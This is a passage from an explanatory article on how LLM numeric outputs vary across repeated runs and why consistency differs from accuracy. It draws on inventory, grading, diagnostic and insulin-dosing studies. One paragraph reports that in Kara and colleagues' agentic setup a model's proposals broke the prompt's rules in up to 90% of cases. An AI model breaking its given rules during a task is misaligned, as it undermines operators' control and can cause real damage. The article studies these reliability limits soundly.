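The rule can also hide one bad run, because a question stays SURE even if the model gets it wrong in one run and right in the other nine. Mixtral was SURE on 98% to 99% of questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across the ten runs. If both figures are correct, the unusual answers must have been concentrated in one or a few runs.

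*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, a 2025 preprint by Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, reports identical general knowledge results for Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.1 2B in every column at all three temperatures. The later conference version corrects several other errors but keeps these identical rows. One set is almost certainly a copying mistake, because the two models' medical results differ clearly, with accuracies of 42.2% and 29.6% at a temperature of 0.3. The general knowledge results are therefore not reliable evidence that a 2-billion-parameter model is as consistent as one with 8 billion.

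The mistake has little effect on the overall comparison. At a temperature of 0.3, the small models were SURE on an average of 69% of questions, excluding one 2-billion-parameter base model that scored only 24%. Removing one of the duplicate rows lowers the average to 68%.

The published medical results contain another impossible figure. At a temperature of 0.3, they list Llama 3 8B instruct as both SURE and right on 50% of questions, but give its accuracy as 40.5%. The model must have answered those questions correctly at least 90% of the time, so they alone would make its accuracy at least 45%.

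The models differed in how they were run as well as in size. According to the preprint, most ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Llama 3.3 70B ran on several processors through an internal service. Qwen2.5 72B needs about 144 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so it would have needed compression or extra memory elsewhere to run on the single processor. These differences could alter the logits slightly, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points, because random sampling at a temperature of 1.0 should have a much larger effect than rounding.

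Question difficulty is a more plausible explanation. Llama 3.3 70B answered about 80% correctly, compared with 62% to 65% for the Llama instruct model, and a model probably has wider margins on questions that are easy for it. But accuracy cannot explain the whole gap, because Mixtral was SURE on nearly every question and answered about 70% correctly. Pinhanez and colleagues also point out that larger models might have memorised more of the questions during training. Memorised answers would not make a warehouse's orders more consistent, because its stock summaries are private and change every night.

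### Evidence that small models vary less

Khatchadourian and Franco found the reverse on financial tasks. They ran five models 16 times per condition. The tasks were answering questions from company filings, writing database queries, and summarising information for a client in a fixed format. The table shows the share of runs that produced identical text.

| Model | Filings, temperature 0 | Filings, temperature 0.2 | Queries, temperature 0 | Summaries, temperature 0 |
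|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The paper recommends models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated financial work, but its results do not support its general conclusion that larger models are inherently less repeatable. At temperature zero, Llama 3.3 70B matched the small models on queries and summaries. Its lower figure on filings comes from four different outputs in 16 runs. By Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses for other comparisons, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

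GPT-OSS-120B is clearly different, with only two identical outputs in 16 on every task at temperature zero. But one unusual model cannot show that size is the cause. Thinking Machines Lab made an even larger model repeatable just by changing its kernels, which contradicts the paper's description of the variation in very large models as a property of their architecture.

GPT-OSS-120B also differs from the small models in design. It writes out its reasoning before answering, which gives rounding differences more tokens to affect. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a small rounding difference could change which ones. Mixture-of-experts models do not always give unstable answers, though, since Mixtral is one and was the steadiest model in the general knowledge test.

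The small models may have scored perfectly partly because the test was easy. Qwen2.5 7B ran locally through a program called Ollama and gave identical outputs whether it received 1, 4 or 16 requests at once. With 16 requests, the average delay on the filings task rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds, so the requests may have spent much of that time waiting in a queue instead of sharing a batch. If so, the test is weak evidence of how the model would behave on a server that uses large batches.

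In a second comparison, a small local model again varied less than a hosted one at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* gave Llama 3.1 8B and the hosted GPT-4o-mini the same open-ended requests 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs was 0.09 for Llama and 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

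The paper treats this fraction as roughly the chance that another run will produce a new answer, but the two can be very different. If half of 30 runs recommended 40 units and the other half 50, the fraction would be only 2/30, or 0.07, yet two runs chosen at random would disagree about half the time. Even if every run gave the same answer, the fraction would be 0.03 over 30 runs and 0.05 over 20. Llama's 0.09 therefore means that each answer had about two or three versions over 30 runs, but it does not show how often each version appeared.

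This comparison cannot show how size affects variation, because the two models were also served differently. Llama ran alone on one processor, while GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers, where the batching and hardware are unknown. The paper describes GPT-4o-mini as the smaller model, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

Llama varied only slightly, but it processed one request at a time with a fixed seed, so its output should have been identical every time. The paper does not explain the differences. Reuse of stored results is one possible cause.

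Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) found in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* that smaller models were more stable than larger ones, even with random sampling, but less accurate. They asked 12 open models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, which of two arguments was better, and allowed only the answers A, B or "Tie". Each model made 13,952 comparisons three times at a temperature of 1. At most 7.75% of the comparisons received different labels across the three runs.

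This is hard to reconcile with the general knowledge results, where Llama 3 8B instruct was UNSURE on half the questions at the same temperature. The smaller number of runs explains only part of the difference. If the model chose between two labels with equal probability on about 10% of the comparisons and never changed its answer on the rest, about 7.75% would differ across three runs, but a ten-run test would still classify about 90% as SURE.

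This may be because some small models strongly prefer one label. A model that always chose argument A would be perfectly stable even if it never compared the arguments. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that small models do not always vary more when sampling is on.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments used different temperatures and different definitions of a matching answer.

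| Study | Temperature | What had to match | Steadier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhanez and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.0 | One letter in at least 9 of 10 runs | Larger |
| Khatchadourian and Franco | 0 and 0.2 | The whole text | Smaller, on some tasks |
| *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* | 0 and 0.7 | The whole text | Local model at 0, neither at 0.7 |
| Yamaoka and colleagues | 0 | Error scores for a set of coefficients | Smaller, with some exceptions |
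| Ocampo and colleagues | 1.0 | One of three labels | Smaller |

Temperature accounts for much of the conflict. Run-to-run variation at temperature zero depends mostly on the server and the number of near-ties, while at higher temperatures it depends mostly on how the model divides probability among its possible answers. The financial study and the general knowledge study therefore measured largely different things. At 0.2, the highest temperature in the financial study, Qwen2.5 7B no longer had an advantage over Llama 3.3 70B on the filings task.

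Answer length and the definition of a match also have a large effect on measured variation. Pinhanez and colleagues found that at a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B instruct chose the same letter at least nine times in ten on 62% of questions. They usually stopped each answer after three tokens, so the model had little chance to choose different words before giving its letter. At the same temperature, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B produced new text in nearly every run when it wrote up to 512 tokens.

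A warehouse model that returns only a quantity gives an answer about as short as a multiple-choice answer, but it has many more possible answers than the four or five options in a multiple-choice question. The multiple-choice results could therefore understate how often its orders change. The whole-text results would overstate it, because they count changes in wording that leave the quantity the same.

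Serving is mixed up with size in several of the comparisons:

- In the financial study, Qwen2.5 7B ran locally and the other four models ran on IBM's hosted service, watsonx.ai. Granite 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B at least used the same service.
- In the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini, one model was local and the other hosted, so size and serving cannot be separated at all.
- In the general knowledge study, Llama 3.3 70B used a different system from the small models.
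- In the experiment with coefficients, both Llama models ran on the servers of a company called Groq. This makes their comparison fairer, but the two could still have had different hardware or traffic.

Running the same model in different ways gives better evidence of how serving affects variation. Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B at temperature zero on a shared hosted service and on their own processors. Its answers varied a great deal on the hosted service but not at all on their own processors, so how much a small model varies can depend on where it runs.

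Rounding errors do not seem to grow with model size, judging by Fu and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 models. Larger models' text may still differ between runs more often if they write longer answers or run on more complicated systems.

With sampling off, how the warehouse runs its model should therefore affect variation more than the model's size does. With sampling on, a small general-purpose model may well vary more than a large one, but the evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions. On other tasks the large model could vary more, so the technician should measure the spread on the warehouse's own prompts.

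### Leading models can vary at temperature zero

Paying for a more capable hosted model does not guarantee steadier numbers. In an experiment by Yamaoka and colleagues, the numbers from both GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash varied substantially over 25 runs at temperature zero. The researchers suggest that the hosted services' hardware or software may be responsible, but they could not test this.

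Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini was consistently steadier than the other from run to run. On the food security diagram, GPT-5.4 ranked the causes correctly in 24 of 25 runs, and Gemini in about half of its runs. On a diagram about cachexia, a wasting disease, Gemini got one ranking right every time. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.64 correctly ranked equations per run, which is consistent with one correct ranking in 16 runs and none in the other nine.

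The GPT-5.4 results come from an unusual mode, because the researchers had to turn off the model's separate reasoning step before they could set the temperature to zero. The prompt still asked for a written explanation before the equation, so a changed word in the explanation could affect the coefficients.

The larger models varied partly because they got the answer right only some of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did not vary on either of these rankings, but it got both wrong in every run.

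## Why a repeatable number can still be wrong

A model is repeatable if it returns the same number each time it receives the same prompt. It is accurate if its numbers are close to the correct value. Running a prompt again tests repeatability but not accuracy, because an error that is the same in every run doesn't make the numbers differ.

### Bias and variance

For repeated answers to one prompt, a standard formula connects the two properties:

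mean squared error = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the answers and the correct value. It equals the variance plus the squared bias, where bias is the average answer minus the correct value. To see why, write each error as the answer's difference from the average answer plus the average answer's difference from the correct value. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the answers gives the variance, the squared bias and a cross term. The cross term is zero because differences from an average add up to zero.

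Suppose the correct order for a part is 50 units. One model always recommends 40, so its bias is −10, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 100. Another model's recommendations average 50 with a standard deviation of 8, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 8², or 64. The first model is more consistent but has the larger mean squared error, as it would whenever the second model's standard deviation was below 10.

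A pipeline might still work better with the steady model. If that model falls short by 10 units on every part, the technician can remove the error by adding 10 to each order, whereas no fixed correction would help the varying model. The steady model is also better if only errors of more than 15 units do harm. It never makes one that large, while the varying model does about 6% of the time, assuming its orders follow a bell curve. However, an order of 50 should trigger the bulk contract, and the steady model would never trigger it.

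Real biases can be much larger than 10 units. In the inventory experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Llama model's average order was 77 units below the most profitable one.

Averaging several runs reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) averaged up to 32 answers per question from the hosted model o4-mini on a set of difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Averaging four runs would cut the varying warehouse model's error from 64 to 16, but the steady model's error would still be 100.

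Hägele and colleagues also calculated the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and found that this share sometimes rises with model size. The share can be high even when answers vary little, because it also depends on bias. A model with a bias of 20 units and a standard deviation of 8 has a share of 64/464, or 14%. A model with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 has a share of 16/20, or 80%, even though its orders vary half as much.

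Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Under the formula used for multiple-choice questions, a model that is right in eight of nine runs scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that repeats the same wrong answer in eight of nine runs scores 0.125. When they reanalysed results from three families of open models, four other measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. That fits the earlier evidence that small models vary more on multiple-choice questions. But the worked examples in the prompts also changed between runs, so the results do not isolate run-to-run variation.

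### Steady answers far from the reference

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the repeatability and accuracy of two small models running locally. Each model scored 300 short responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, using the same instructions. Nine people also scored the responses, and their average served as the reference. Their scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of people.

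| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses given three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Bias | +23.04 | +9.54 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |

Llama's judgments varied less from run to run but were less accurate. Its mean squared error must be at least 27.71², or 768. The published standard deviations imply that its run-to-run variance was no more than about 20. Run-to-run variation therefore accounted for less than 3% of the error, and repeating the runs could not have revealed the rest.

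Llama's three scores for the same response differed on only about eight of the 300 responses, but those differences were large. The standard deviation on those eight averaged about 10 points, which is what two identical scores and a third 22 points away would give.

Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would remove the model's general leniency, but it would not change which responses scored higher than others, so the correlation with human scores would stay at 0.275. A fixed correction works well only if the model is wrong by a similar amount each time.

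The study's three repeats are too few to rule out occasional changes. All the responses came from one weak model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and judges that overrate poor answers may overrate good ones less. Tiwari describes low, medium and high temperatures for GPT-2 but gives no temperature for the judges. If the judges used greedy decoding, their consistency may come mostly from that setting.

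Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found a similar gap in three large hosted models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model selected genes ten times at temperature zero from a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer samples. When asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes, each model returned the same selection in all ten runs. Gemini's list fully matched the top 20 from a standard statistical analysis, while GPT-5.2's shared five genes with it and Claude's shared none. Picking 20 genes at random would match about three.

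This comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.2. The models were told to consider both the size of each gene's effect and its statistical significance, but the reference ranked genes by significance alone. In a second task, the models had to list every gene whose adjusted p-value, a measure of significance, was above 0.05 and no higher than 0.10. This task had only one correct answer, a list of 35 genes that a simple filter on one column can find. The models usually returned identical lists in every run, yet their Jaccard similarity to the correct list was only 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini and zero for Claude.

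### The argument from agreement

Many systems treat agreement between runs as a sign that an answer is correct. A common method called self-consistency runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most frequent answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) traces it to the idea that different lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while errors diverge. The argument depends on three premises:

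1. Each question has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones.
2. A run is more likely to produce the correct answer than any particular wrong one.
3. Runs make mistakes independently of one another.

If all three hold, agreement between runs is strong evidence that the number is right. Suppose a model recommends the correct order quantity for any part 60% of the time, and each of eight wrong quantities 5% of the time. Two runs will both give the correct quantity 36% of the time (0.6²) and the same wrong quantity 2% of the time (8 × 0.05²). So when two runs match, they are right 36 times out of 38, or about 95% of the time.

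A reorder quantity has many possible wrong values, but models favour a few round numbers, so two wrong orders may match more often than this calculation suggests.

A widespread misconception can make a model more likely to give a wrong answer than the correct one. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested three hosted models on Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Each model's overall accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points across five runs. Yet with all three prompt styles, every model wrongly accepted the statement that one team member, the Product Owner, is mainly responsible for engaging stakeholders. Under the official guide, this job belongs to the whole team, but the researchers point out that people have for years assigned it to the Product Owner in online discussions.

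The weakest premise is that mistakes are independent across runs. Separate runs use independent random draws, but they share parameters and a prompt. If training has led the model to underestimate supplier delays, that error affects every run. Suppose a model always gives the correct order for 60% of parts and, for each of the other 40%, repeats the same wrong order on every run. Its accuracy is still 60%, as in the earlier example, but its runs agree on every part, so agreement doesn't indicate which orders are right.

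A small model can get the same question wrong every time it is asked. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The model was right all ten times on 48.2% of questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. If each answer had an independent 57% chance of being right, roughly the model's overall accuracy, the model would have been wrong all ten times on only about one question in 5,000. The ten wrong answers to a question may have differed, so the model may have given the same wrong answer all ten times on fewer than 36.5% of questions.

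Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why repeated runs of a model agree on wrong answers. They collected several batches of 32 answers to each question. To predict the agreement in one batch, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced almost all the agreement among wrong answers. The models were consistently more likely to give certain wrong answers than others. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra runs only make that answer more certain to win a vote among the runs.

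Reasoning before answering can make wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models across five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Answers that vary less after reasoning are therefore not necessarily better.

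### When agreement is informative

Agreement between runs is some evidence that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's hosted GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course who asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Ding measured the rank correlation between how often a model gave its most common answer and whether that answer was correct, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match in ranking. The correlation was positive in all 12 comparisons but weak to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.59.

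The relationship was stronger on competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 (correlations of 0.31 to 0.59), than on science questions with four options (0.20 to 0.38). This fits the first premise, since wrong answers can scatter more widely when more of them are possible.

Agreement was least informative about accuracy for the full-size GPT-4.1, the model whose answers to the science questions agreed most often. At least 80% of its answers matched on 77% of the question sets, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. With greedy decoding on a single local machine, every run should give the same answer, right or wrong, so agreement shows nothing about accuracy.

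In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 sampled runs from those that varied, then tested ways to detect each kind. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of questions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

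| Check | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings across ten sampled answers | 0.45–0.52 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.62–0.75 | 0.76–0.84 |

The first row partly follows from the definitions, because an error counts as repeated only if the sampled answers agree. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Checking the spread of answers should therefore catch a larger share of a small model's mistakes than of a large one's, at least on factual questions like these.

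Disagreement between runs gives the warehouse a reason to distrust an order, but agreement is a weaker reason to trust one. The same caution applies to the multiple-choice questions that Pinhanez and colleagues classed as SURE.

### Confidence that a model states

Asking a model how confident it is takes only one run, but a small model's answer often isn't useful. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets, although accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8%.

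A technician could correct the overall level of confidence by comparing stated confidence with past accuracy. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 are right 60% of the time, the software can replace 95 with 60. But Shen proves that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The original scores did this poorly, with AUROC values between 0.47 and 0.66. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 89.2% of school science questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was only 0.51.

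Cacioli compared Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence with the spread in its probabilities. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but answered only 57.2% correctly, and its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of its probabilities over the answer's first token predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli also reports a figure of 0.999 for ten repeated runs, but it comes from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which the warehouse could not do without already knowing the right order.

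There is little evidence on whether agreement across complete runs predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. Ding compared the two using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had one of 0.21. The margins of error were wide, and the software could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions.

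The type of question also affects how well a model's confidence matches its performance. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and actual performance, where lower is better. On trivia, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 0.272, hardly better than the 0.275 for random confidence values. On arithmetic word problems, it scored 0.044, against 0.312 for random values. The arithmetic score does not show that the model can identify its few mistakes, because a model that is nearly always right can get a good Brier score by always giving high confidence.

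For a recommended quantity, the model can give a range instead of a percentage. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and give ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. Adjusting the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction raised the figure to 99%. To make a similar adjustment, the warehouse would need past stock summaries and the best order for each, worked out afterwards.

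## What a varying number does to an unreviewed decision

The warehouse's ordering software acts on a single run. In the reorder example at a temperature of 1, that run returns 40 units with probability 0.546, 50 with probability 0.404 and 100 with probability 0.050. The harm from this spread depends on how the software uses the number.

### Thresholds

An order of 50 or more triggers the bulk contract. This happens with probability 0.454, so two runs disagree about half the time on whether to enter the contract. Suppose the warehouse doesn't need the contract, and entering it costs £50 in fees. The spread then costs an average of 0.454 × £50 = £22.70 a night, although most of the orders that trigger the contract are only 10 units above the usual order.

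Run-to-run variation mostly changes decisions in borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a choice and its probability instead of text. Jev judged the same set of chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. In all of these cases, Jev's average probability for "criterion met" was between 0.4 and 0.6.

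A model can also repeat its choice while the probability behind it changes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 test items twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of them, but the probabilities behind the choices shifted by as much as 0.111. Software that acts only when a probability exceeds 0.9, for example, could therefore act in one run and not in the next.

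General-purpose models tend to be less consistent, and a few cases account for much of the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the hosted models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly judged which of two answers was better for each of 29 questions, at a temperature of 1. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but the median question had a flip rate of 4% to 6%. Each model's flip rate exceeded 20% on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's reached 56% on one.

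Some thresholds depend on other people's scores. An employer that interviews the top 20 applicants has no fixed pass mark, so a change in one applicant's score can push another off the list. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) ran several models seven times on 572 CVs. Shortlist membership changed by up to 18% for the hosted model GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models used coarse scoring scales that left many applicants tied at the cut-off.

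### Rare large orders

The order for 100 units appears in only 5% of runs, but it can account for most of the cost. Suppose the right order is 40, each surplus unit costs £1 to store, and any order above 70 overflows the shelf and needs outside storage for a further £200. Leaving the contract aside, an order of 50 costs £10 and an order of 100 costs £260. The expected cost is:

0.404 × £10 + 0.050 × £260 = £4.04 + £13.00 = £17.04

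The rare order contributes 76% of that total. On most nights the warehouse would have a small surplus or none, and a ten-run test would miss the order for 100 about 60% of the time. But over 30 nights with similar prompts, the chance of at least one such order is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If 1,000 parts had this distribution, the warehouse would place about 50 of these orders every night.

### Chains of steps

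Many pipelines call a model several times before anything happens. One call might forecast sales, another set the order and a third choose a delivery date. If a pipeline has twenty independent steps and each returns an out-of-range number 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

A third of executions would therefore contain a failure. For that share to fall to 5%, each step could fail only about 0.26% of the time.

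The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If an ambiguous stock summary made all twenty steps fail together, only 2% of executions would contain a failure, but every step in those executions would fail. The average number of failures per execution is 0.4 in both cases.

Numbers that each stay within range can also produce a widely varying result when combined. If a pipeline multiplies four independent estimates, each with a coefficient of variation of 10%, the product has a coefficient of variation of sqrt(1.01^4 − 1), or about 20%.

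A failure rate measured in a short pipeline may not hold in a longer one. Kara and colleagues compared their conventional control loop with an "agentic" version, in which the model decided when to read data and when to act. The share of Qwen3.5-9B's proposals that broke the rules rose from 5.6% to 10.6% in the sensor network. In a second simulation, where the model cut network links to contain malware, the share rose from 43.5% to 90.0%. The researchers suggest that as text from earlier steps accumulates, it competes with the rules in the prompt. These figures measure rule-breaking, not differences between repeated runs, but they are a reason to test the whole chain instead of multiplying rates from single steps.

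### When an action changes the next input

Tonight's order changes tomorrow's stock summary. If one run orders 40 units and another orders 100, the next night's prompts will differ, and stock levels in the two cases may diverge further even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt from then on.

A simple model shows when an error fades and when it grows:

tomorrow's error = a × today's error + new random error

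Here the error is the difference between actual and ideal stock, and a is the fraction that carries over. If the model responds to a surplus of 60 units by ordering 60 fewer, a is 0. If it does not adjust its order for the surplus, a is 1. If it wrongly treats the large delivery as a sign of strong demand and orders even more, a is above 1. The table assumes that each night's order adds a random error with a standard deviation of 13 units, as in the reorder example.

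| Fraction carried over (a) | What remains of a 60-unit error after 10 nights | Long-run standard deviation of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 30 |
| 1 | 60 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 156 | grows without limit, and faster |

The middle column covers a single error, and the last column includes new errors every night. A model that corrects half of each error is almost as steady as one that corrects all of it, but a model that corrects only a tenth of each error has more than twice the spread.

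*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* studied this effect in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments usually take two weeks. Human players often forget what they have already ordered, so small changes in customer demand turn into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

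When language models took over all four roles, a similar effect appeared across repeated runs with identical customer demand. Retailers' orders were fairly consistent from run to run, but orders varied more the closer a role was to the factory, and this variation could also grow over time. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". For many earlier models, total costs varied across identical runs by 13% to 46% of the mean.

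Engineers already have tools for analysing random errors in feedback systems. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a model's output as the ideal value plus an error, and describe the error by the chance that it exceeds a given size:

P(|error| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

For a part that needs 40 units, the warehouse model's error exceeds 10 units with probability 0.05, so β(10) could be set at 0.05. Du and Chan argue that if the rest of the system damps disturbances by itself, errors with a known bound should cause deviations with a known bound. The bound on the deviations grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's decisions. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The warehouse has no separate controller to damp disturbances, so it depends on the model to correct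 its own earlier errors.

### Submitting the same case again

If someone can enter the same case several times and keep the best result, a varying number becomes a weakness in the rule. At p = 0.454, the chance that at least one of five tries crosses the line is:

1 − 0.546^5 = 0.95

A supplier who wants the bulk contract and can make the warehouse's software rerun would therefore nearly always get it. Even if each try had only a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), the chance of at least one success would be 23% in five tries, 40% in ten and 51% in fourteen.

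This variation makes the decision unfair as well as insecure. Suppose two people submit identical applications to a system that approves each one with probability 0.454. The first applies once. The second knows that each application gets a fresh draw and applies five times. Their chances of being approved at least once are 45% and 95%, and the difference comes only from the second person's knowledge and persistence.

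Repeated submissions can happen without bad intent. Software often resends a request after a delay, and an employee may rerun a recommendation that looks odd but never one that looks convenient. Both can shift the results if the system keeps only the preferred answer. Making the model return the same answer to identical requests removes the benefit of resubmitting them, but an applicant could still change a few words and get a different answer.

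### The carbohydrate study

The largest published example of a varying number with a direct physical consequence comes from diabetes care. People with type 1 diabetes often base their insulin dose on the carbohydrate in a meal. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little leaves it high. In April 2026, Tim Street, who has type 1 diabetes, published an experiment in Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* and in a preprint.

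Street sent 13 photographs of food to four leading hosted models in 26,904 queries, using a prompt adapted from one in iAPS, an open-source automated insulin system. Each model received each photograph 495 to 561 times at a temperature of 0.01, according to the preprint's abstract as YeGoblynQueenne quoted it in an online discussion. Street converted the carbohydrate estimates into insulin doses at one unit per 10 grams.

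| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Median range of doses (units) | Widest range for one photograph (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 | 42.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for a photograph of paella had the widest range, from 55 to 484 grams. Those estimates imply doses of 5.5 and 48.4 units. Street had no reference value for the paella, so the study can't show which estimates were most accurate. The range depends on the two most extreme of about 500 answers, and a typical pair would be much closer together.

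Five photographs had stronger reference values, taken from packet labels or weighed portions. On these, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would have caused a dosing error of more than 5 units, which Street treats as the threshold for severe low blood sugar. Its worst answer would have added 11.3 units to the dose for a 34-gram meal that needs only 3.4 units. GPT-5.4 would have caused an error of more than 2 units in 37% of queries, while Claude would have caused none that large.

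Despite its record on those five photographs, Claude was not always accurate. One showed a cheese sandwich with 40 grams of carbohydrate, according to the bread's label. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 grams. Claude's 510 answers had a coefficient of variation of 0.3%, and all of them were about 12 grams too low. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 74 grams and varied a lot.

The prompt also required a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food. These scores were almost unrelated to accuracy (correlations between −0.01 and −0.17). Claude's average error was 17.3 grams when it reported confidence above 0.85 and 9.1 grams when it reported less, so an app that accepted only Claude's high-confidence estimates would have kept the less accurate ones.

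Some of the spread may have come from how the models identified the food. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified deli meat in the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers, which could have raised its estimates.

One reader objected that the study needed a comparison with people, who also misjudge carbohydrates. The objection is serious because a person who stops using the model has to estimate some other way. AJMC (2026) reports that Yao Qin, an AI researcher with type 1 diabetes, described counting by hand as slow and error-prone. *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* cites studies in which agreement among nutritionists before training was as low as 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

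Street replied that people are inaccurate but generally give a narrower spread of estimates. The nutritionists' figure doesn't settle this, because it comes from comparing different people's estimates, not one person's repeated estimates. A fair test would ask the same people about the same photographs several times, far enough apart that they forget their earlier answers. Diabettech's later post *Almost AGI?* argues that newer models still haven't been shown to beat people at the task.

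A peer-reviewed study confirms that repeated estimates of the same photograph vary, and separates this from the effect of taking a different photograph. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, analysed 20 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same meal, either from two camera angles or with the dishes arranged differently. They sent each picture 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. For two pictures A and B of one meal, the average squared difference between an estimate from each is:

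(mean for A − mean for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

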